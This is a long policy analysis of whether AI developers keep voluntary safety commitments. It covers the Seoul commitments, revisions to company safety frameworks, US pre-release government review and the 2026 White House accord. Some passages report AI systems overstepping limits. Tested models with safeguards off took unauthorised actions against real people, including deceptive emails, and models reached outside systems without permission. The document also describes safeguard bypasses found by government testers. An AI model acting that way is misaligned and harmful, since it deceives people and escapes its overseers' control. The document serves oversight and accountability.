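In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

This time the companies promised to hold models back in some circumstances. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and how it would keep risks below them. If no precautions were enough, it would not develop or deploy the model.

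The commitments also covered more models than the first White House text did. They applied to any highly capable general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, including models from companies that had only caught up with the leader.

However, each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and assess its own models against them. It could also change its approach if it publicly explained why. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross and still claim to be keeping the commitments.

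The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, but they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII committed them to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models' risks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsider had taken part.

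Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That deadline makes this the easiest promise to check. Four more companies had signed by the time the summit opened, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows the status of all 20 signatories in March 2025.

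| Status in March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a draft | xAI | None |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Counting xAI's draft, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including 10 of the original 16. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 companies in December 2025, when the other eight signatories were ten months late in publishing the frameworks they had promised.

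METR counted frameworks but did not judge whether they were good enough. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded their contents and found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, classes four of the ten as having partly complied and six as having fallen short.

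No company scored higher than Anthropic, which got a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project criticized every framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, for having vague thresholds. A vague threshold makes a company's promise to withhold a model hard to test, because the company can usually argue that the model has not crossed it.

Still, the deadline probably had some effect, at least on timing. Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their first frameworks within about two weeks of it, though they may have been planning to write them anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses all twelve frameworks, notes that legislation now uses them as a point of reference.

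### Disputed safety reports

The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it the company's most capable yet, but published no safety report with it. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics thought this broke the promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

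Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. One governance expert called it "meager". In May the company said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version of the model, and a longer report appeared in late June (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), a complaint signed by 63 parliamentarians from across the United Kingdom. The letter argues that Google could not escape its obligations by labelling a publicly available model "experimental". The signatories asked Google to treat public access as deployment, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say which outside bodies tested each model and when.

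A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

That reply addresses only part of the complaint. Google may well have tested the model properly, but the parliamentarians also objected to what it had told the public. Google had earlier refused to tell journalists whether the British institute was involved. It confirmed the institute's involvement five months after the launch, even though paragraph VIII covered that kind of information.

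Google has a better defence on timing, because neither set of commitments gives a deadline for reporting on a particular model. But neither exempts experimental versions, and a report published weeks after launch can't help anyone decide whether to use the model before then. Google's late reporting broke the spirit of the commitments, and Google probably also broke the wording of the Seoul commitment on outside testers until it named one.

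OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, also in 2025, is easier to defend. The company said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. If so, the model fell outside both sets of commitments, which cover only models at or beyond the frontier. The case shows a gap in the commitments more than a breach of them, since a company decides for itself whether a model is at the frontier, and a model slightly below it can still be dangerous or reach many people.

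xAI has a weaker record. Its draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models, and the company missed its own three-month deadline for a revised version. In July it launched Grok 4 without a system card. After researchers at rival companies criticised this, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card and a revised framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. As with Google, the reply was that tests had taken place, which left outsiders to take the results on trust.

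These disputes arose because anyone can see when a report is missing. A company that publishes a long report describing poor tests is less likely to attract a letter from parliamentarians. Nobody could fine Google or xAI for the delays, but both published more after public criticism. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one, yet Meta faced no comparable campaign in Britain.

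### Has disclosure improved?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 pieces of information they could publish. Some of this information, such as the wages paid to people who label training data, has little to do with safety. The index is still useful because its researchers have repeated it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments only once.

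| Edition | Developers | Average score | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers supplied reports about themselves |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers revised the criteria |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. But in 2023 the researchers relied on their own search for public information, while in 2024 developers also supplied reports. On average, each report included new information relevant to about 17 indicators. Without it, the 2024 average score might have been only a few points above the 2023 average. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from researchers asking companies questions and publishing the answers. That is still encouraging, since the researchers had no legal power to demand answers.

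The apparent decline in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and received a lower score. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

A company's score relative to the others is somewhat more informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Meta's Llama 2 ranked first in 2023, and the company was still slightly above average in 2024, but by 2025 it was nine points below. Mistral's score fell further, from 55 to 18. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments between the 2024 and 2025 assessments. Harder criteria alone don't explain why their scores fell so much more than the average,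 so both companies probably did become less open.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also suggests that customers can influence what companies disclose more than promises do. According to the project's own website, companies that sell mainly to other businesses score much better than the rest, especially on disclosing what went into making a model. Business buyers may demand this information before signing a contract. If so, a promise to a government adds most when customers don't ask for the information, but a company then loses little by breaking the promise.

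### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu at the start, and 01.AI and MiniMax later. By December 2025, none of them had published a framework, while 9 of the 11 American signatories and 3 of the 6 from other countries had. France's Mistral had not published one either, but China had the worst record of any country with more than one signatory.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develop some of China's best-known open models, were not among the 20 signatories. DeepSeek did join the Chinese industry's own safety pledges of December 2024, which include testing models for severe threats, being more transparent about risks and setting up teams responsible for safety. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, has published an article on how these pledges mirror the Seoul commitments.

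There is much less evidence about how well companies have kept the domestic pledges. That matters because people all over the world download DeepSeek's models. Even without frameworks, Chinese developers must satisfy regulators at home before offering many AI services to the Chinese public, and they may see little reason to write another document for foreign governments. Britain also has less leverage over a company whose customers and investors are mostly in China than over Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

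### The Dumfries House Principles

Governments and other public institutions are still collecting promises. In September 2026, leading AI companies reached an accord with the White House, and King Charles met people from the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland. After further private talks, the charity that organised them published ten principles for "human-centred" AI on 4 December, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

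The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and it is unclear who has promised to follow them. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says powerful companies have put their names to the principles, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. The principles are too new to judge their effect. Without named signatories, critics will find it harder to hold a particular company to the principles than it was to hold Google to paragraph VIII.

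## Do developers keep their own release limits under competition?

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul contain their most specific statements about when they will hold back a model. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it when a limit hurts its business. Comparing successive versions is therefore one way to see how well companies keep their limits under competition.

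### How a framework limits release

A typical framework names a dangerous capability, explains how the company will test for it, lists the required safeguards, and rules out release until they are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current in December, includes one such capability: helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.

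It is difficult to test how much biological risk a model poses. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

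Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards anyway, as a precaution. These include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, and security measures against theft of the weights.

The rule against release has changed most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do, but it no longer has a general rule against release. Its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead, and the company publishes its reasons.

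### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, after widening the exceptions to it.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | May loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | May lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
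| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Promises stronger safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards too |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | May pause whenever it thinks fit | Same as 3.0 |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about a rival. If it can't show whether the rival's safeguards are strong or weak, it now needs only basic ones, whereas the earlier rule would have required strong ones.

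Version 3.4 still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must first match their precautions. Neither requirement would apply if one careless competitor were a month behind Anthropic.

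Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face this situation, but it acknowledged in the new policy that no developer had yet done so.

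Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing weights was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic proposed binding rules four months later. On balance, though, they came to favour the new version, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred that it be honest rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

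In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. Nonbinding goals can still lead to completed work. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method that was at least as good as its outside testers at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October, nearly three months early, although it judged the result itself.

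### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Competition first helped to spread safety frameworks and later loosened them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and counts this as a success for the "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company leading this race also encourages others to build more powerful AI. The spread of safety policies does not make up for that if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

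OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version keeps two of the four original risk levels, "high" and "critical". It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated "high", and also during development for one rated "critical". OpenAI explains in the framework that its earlier models were too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but that stronger ones would need more planning. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for making it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation, and for adding a clause about rivals.

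That clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions OpenAI set, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective.

The announcement is probably the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is public, a second may add little to the total. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards considerably and still meet that condition. Staying more protective than the rival would stop OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but if the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could still weaken its own a great deal.

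Such clauses have a good argument in their favor, however. In the two-developer game, a developer does worst if it waits and the other doesn't, so an unconditional promise to wait is hard to keep. A conditional promise also gives rivals a reason to be careful, but only if developers can see one another's safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024. Its tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. In the February 2025 version, Google said its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions protect society only if others take them too. This gives Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, since Google can invoke it without a rival first releasing a dangerous model.

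Developers don't always weaken their safety frameworks when a rival does. Google added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it must test for.

Meta's framework of February 2025 barred the company from releasing a model rated as high risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate. This rule was potentially strict for open weights, because filters on a hosted service don't protect a downloaded copy. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the danger enough. The word "uniquely" makes this limit depend on rivals as well, because Meta's model would not uniquely enable an attack that a competitor's open model already made possible. The least careful developer can therefore set the baseline, as with gpt-oss.

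### When thresholds led to safeguards

Companies have nevertheless acted on their thresholds several times. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and the costs were reasonable. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026 OpenAI tightened security and restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest abilities because it was concerned about critical cyber capabilities.

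None of these thresholds kept a model off the market for long. The cases are good evidence that companies will pay for safeguards they can build fairly quickly, but they don't show what a company would do if the safeguards took two years to build.

Anthropic also changed some of its rules shortly before they applied. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one, saying that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May, eight days before it launched Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal the weights. That is plausible, but the timing suggests that the company may have fitted the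 standard to the security it had ready.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic repeatedly revised another threshold as its models approached it. In its earlier policy, a model would reach this threshold if it could replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

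Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level. The remaining threshold is reached when AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Suppose effective computing power, which reflects both more chips and better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate, two years of growth would happen in one, making it 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were doubling that pace. For example, progress might have slowed by half without the tools, which only brought it back to its old rate. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and argued that a steady trend was not a sign of it.

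A month later the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

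The next day, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reading METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic thought its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, but was unsure.

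Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find a way around it. The February and July revisions fit that prediction better than the November announcement does. By November, however, such an announcement committed Anthropic to relatively little. Its plans for models beyond the threshold include more monitoring of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports, but its duty to delay depends on its competitors.

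This illustrates a problem that Williams and Freund describe. A company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it means a costly pause. The company can be more candid if the consequence is little more than extra reports and security work, but then the threshold restrains it less.

### Who can find a breach?

A developer's employees are best placed to notice when it breaches its own limits. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive its unredacted risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At OpenAI, leaders can accept or reject safety recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

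Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, published in October 2024, found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and others had not been designed to provide the safety margin that its policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by relaxing two of the rules it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. It argued that rushing tests made them worse, which may well be true.

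A more worrying lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. Classifiers are central to the ASL-3 safeguards, so a company can fail to keep a promise without knowing it.

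The outside evaluator METR found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This was not a breach, because Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement to its own executives.

Anthropic also controls what reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though it redacted nothing. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more private information, but it discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed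 up other developers, so competition can make a promise harder to check as well as harder to keep.

### Rival pressure or bad drafting?

Developers may weaken their promises because competition makes them too hard to keep, or because the first thresholds were poorly set and companies learned from using them. Anthropic gives both reasons, and both are partly true.

If a company changes its rules only because it is learning, it should tighten some burdensome rules as well as loosen others, whereas pressure from rivals should mostly lead it to loosen rules that could delay a launch. Anthropic has become stricter about reporting, outside review and oversight by the trust that helps govern the company, but less strict about pausing and future security. That pattern fits rival pressure better, although the original security rules may have been unrealistic.

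Another way to distinguish bad drafting from competitive pressure is to check whether a company that changes a threshold keeps the consequence of crossing it. Unclear tests for biological weapons are a reason to write better tests, or to apply the safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic did in 2025, but they are not by themselves a reason to give up pausing. A company without competitors could wait as long as it needed for better evidence or better security. Bad drafting therefore explains many of the changed definitions, but competition better explains why the promise to pause was dropped.

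If a company still objects to a strict limit when its rivals face the same one, the problem is probably the limit itself rather than competition. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous releases by any large developer, which suggests that it objects less to strict limits when they apply to everyone. Internal drafts and board minutes would be stronger evidence because they could show whether executives were reacting to a failed test or to a competitor's launch date.

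Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 complicates the argument that competition stops developers from keeping their own limits. The company slowed down alone, although its rivals were close and its policy did not clearly require it to. In June it had warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic was still able to pause under competition, though competition had made it unwilling to promise in advance that it would.

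## What has voluntary review before release achieved in the United States?

An outside tester can find faults that a developer missed or did not look for. The US government has done some of this testing since 2024, though no federal law requires developers to take part. The testing began with agreements between the government and two companies. By the end of 2026, the government also had a review framework that the public cannot read and an accord that six companies had signed with the president.

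### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, which did not include Meta.

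CAISI's testers can examine a model before and after its release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also give them a version with reduced or no safeguards. Such a version is useful for testing because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that people could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses.

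That is an improvement, but fixing a flaw burdens a company much less than postponing a launch. CAISI cannot block a release, and the number of assessments does not show how often an assessment changed a developer's plans. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its work changes what companies release and how.

Testing a model without its safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off important cyber safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. A government that tests dangerous models therefore needs secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

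CAISI also has a weak position within the government. It has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it fairly easily. Its appointed director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in 2026, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Staff who saw this may hesitate to report something the White House does not want to hear.

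Companies have their own reasons to take part in voluntary review. Ronald Lewis, of the software security firm Black Duck, told SecureWorld that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. Companies that join early can also influence how officials define a safe model. These motives do not make the tests worthless, but they do make a company's willingness to be tested weak evidence that it would accept an unwelcome result.

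### Executive Order 14409

The administration wanted closer involvement after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. In May, President Trump declined to sign a first version of an executive order because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. He signed a second version on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the only substantive difference was how long the government could have a model before release, which was cut from up to 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product launches, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

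The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a process with roughly these steps:

1. The government measures a model's cyber capabilities with classified tests. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
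3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

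The designation depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements. The order does not specify what should happen if the government finds a serious danger. It states that it does not authorise any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

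Under a standard clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 50 days, or favoured one developer's partners over another's, the order would give the developer no grounds to sue. The developer could refuse to take part next time, but it would risk annoying those officials.

### Three releases that changed

The government affected three releases in June, before it had finished designing the framework.

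| Model | What changed | How the government acted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody could use it from 12 June until 1 July | Export-control directive |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody could use it from 12 June; a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regained access on 26 June | Export-control directive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Only about 20 approved customers could use it at first; wider release followed in July | Request |

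The directive to Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order and relied on a different power. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology goes to foreigners. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier AI. The letter that ended the restrictions, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers both ordinary and deemed exports.

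The directive seems to have made Anthropic change its safeguards as well as its launch schedule. The government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reports that in the words of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could mean better protection against hackers or something more political, and outsiders have trouble telling which without a published standard.

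OpenAI's case is closer to the process in the order, because the government and the developer agreed on a first group of users, though the government apparently had the final say. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports.

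OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 did not exceed the company's own risk threshold. According to The US News' *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*, OpenAI also said that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. The company might therefore have released the model in stages anyway, but it very likely would not have asked the White House to approve each customer.

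### A framework the public cannot read

The administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and they agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources, including those who spoke to Nolan.

According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several groups of officials, rather than a single agency, would share the work of reviewing a model.

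Officials reportedly asked to receive models as close to launch as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model are more informative than tests of an early version, but they leave the developer less time to fix any problems they reveal. The government would hold the model in a high-security environment, record who used it, and limit access by the company's employees. Those limits could close a gap in most release rules, which let a company use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone else sees it, but they could also interrupt the company's safety testing.

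The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, the omission that MacCarthy criticised. A developer could therefore avoid review by releasing a model's weights openly, which nobody can reverse. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry US officials most, although their developers would have little reason to volunteer for review.

Smaller developers had a different complaint: some companies that publish weights did not know whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, and that a few large companies were shaping the rules in private. Being excluded may also help some of them, since a company trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Without the framework's text, these companies cannot tell whether it helps or hurts them.

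Other critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong, but most disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the test questions could help developers train a model to pass and could teach attackers what to look for, which is a reasonable argument for keeping them secret. That argument doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

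Secrecy also makes it very hard to say what the framework has achieved. The three clear cases of government influence on a release all predate it. GPT-6 Astra looks like the kind of model the framework was designed for, and OpenAI launched it in stages in September, much as the June order envisages. But OpenAI attributed its caution to its own tests and safety framework, so the launch is not good evidence that government review changed anything.

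### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' models reached outside systems without permission during testing.

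Each company is supposed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
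4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord requires more outside checking than the Seoul commitments did. But none of its four layers includes the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control. Nor do they require a company to publish its results or show a model to the government before release. The auditors could end up checking management systems instead of results, as auditors did in the chemical industry.

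The companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

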